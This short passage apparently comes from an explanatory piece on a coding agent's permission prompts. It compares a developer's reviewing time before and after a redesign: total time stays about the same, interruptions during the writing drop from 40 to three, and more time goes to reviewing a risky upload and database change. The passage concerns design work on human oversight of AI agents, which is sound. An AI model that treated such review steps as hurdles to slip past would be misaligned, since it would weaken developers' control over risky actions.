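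The developer now spends 490 seconds on the agent, compared with 480 before, so the redesign saves no reviewing time. But prompts interrupt the writing three times instead of 40, and take up 160 seconds of the writing time instead of 480. The other 330 seconds come before the writing starts or after it ends. The developer now spends 95 seconds in total on the upload and the database change, which could do the most damage, instead of about 24.
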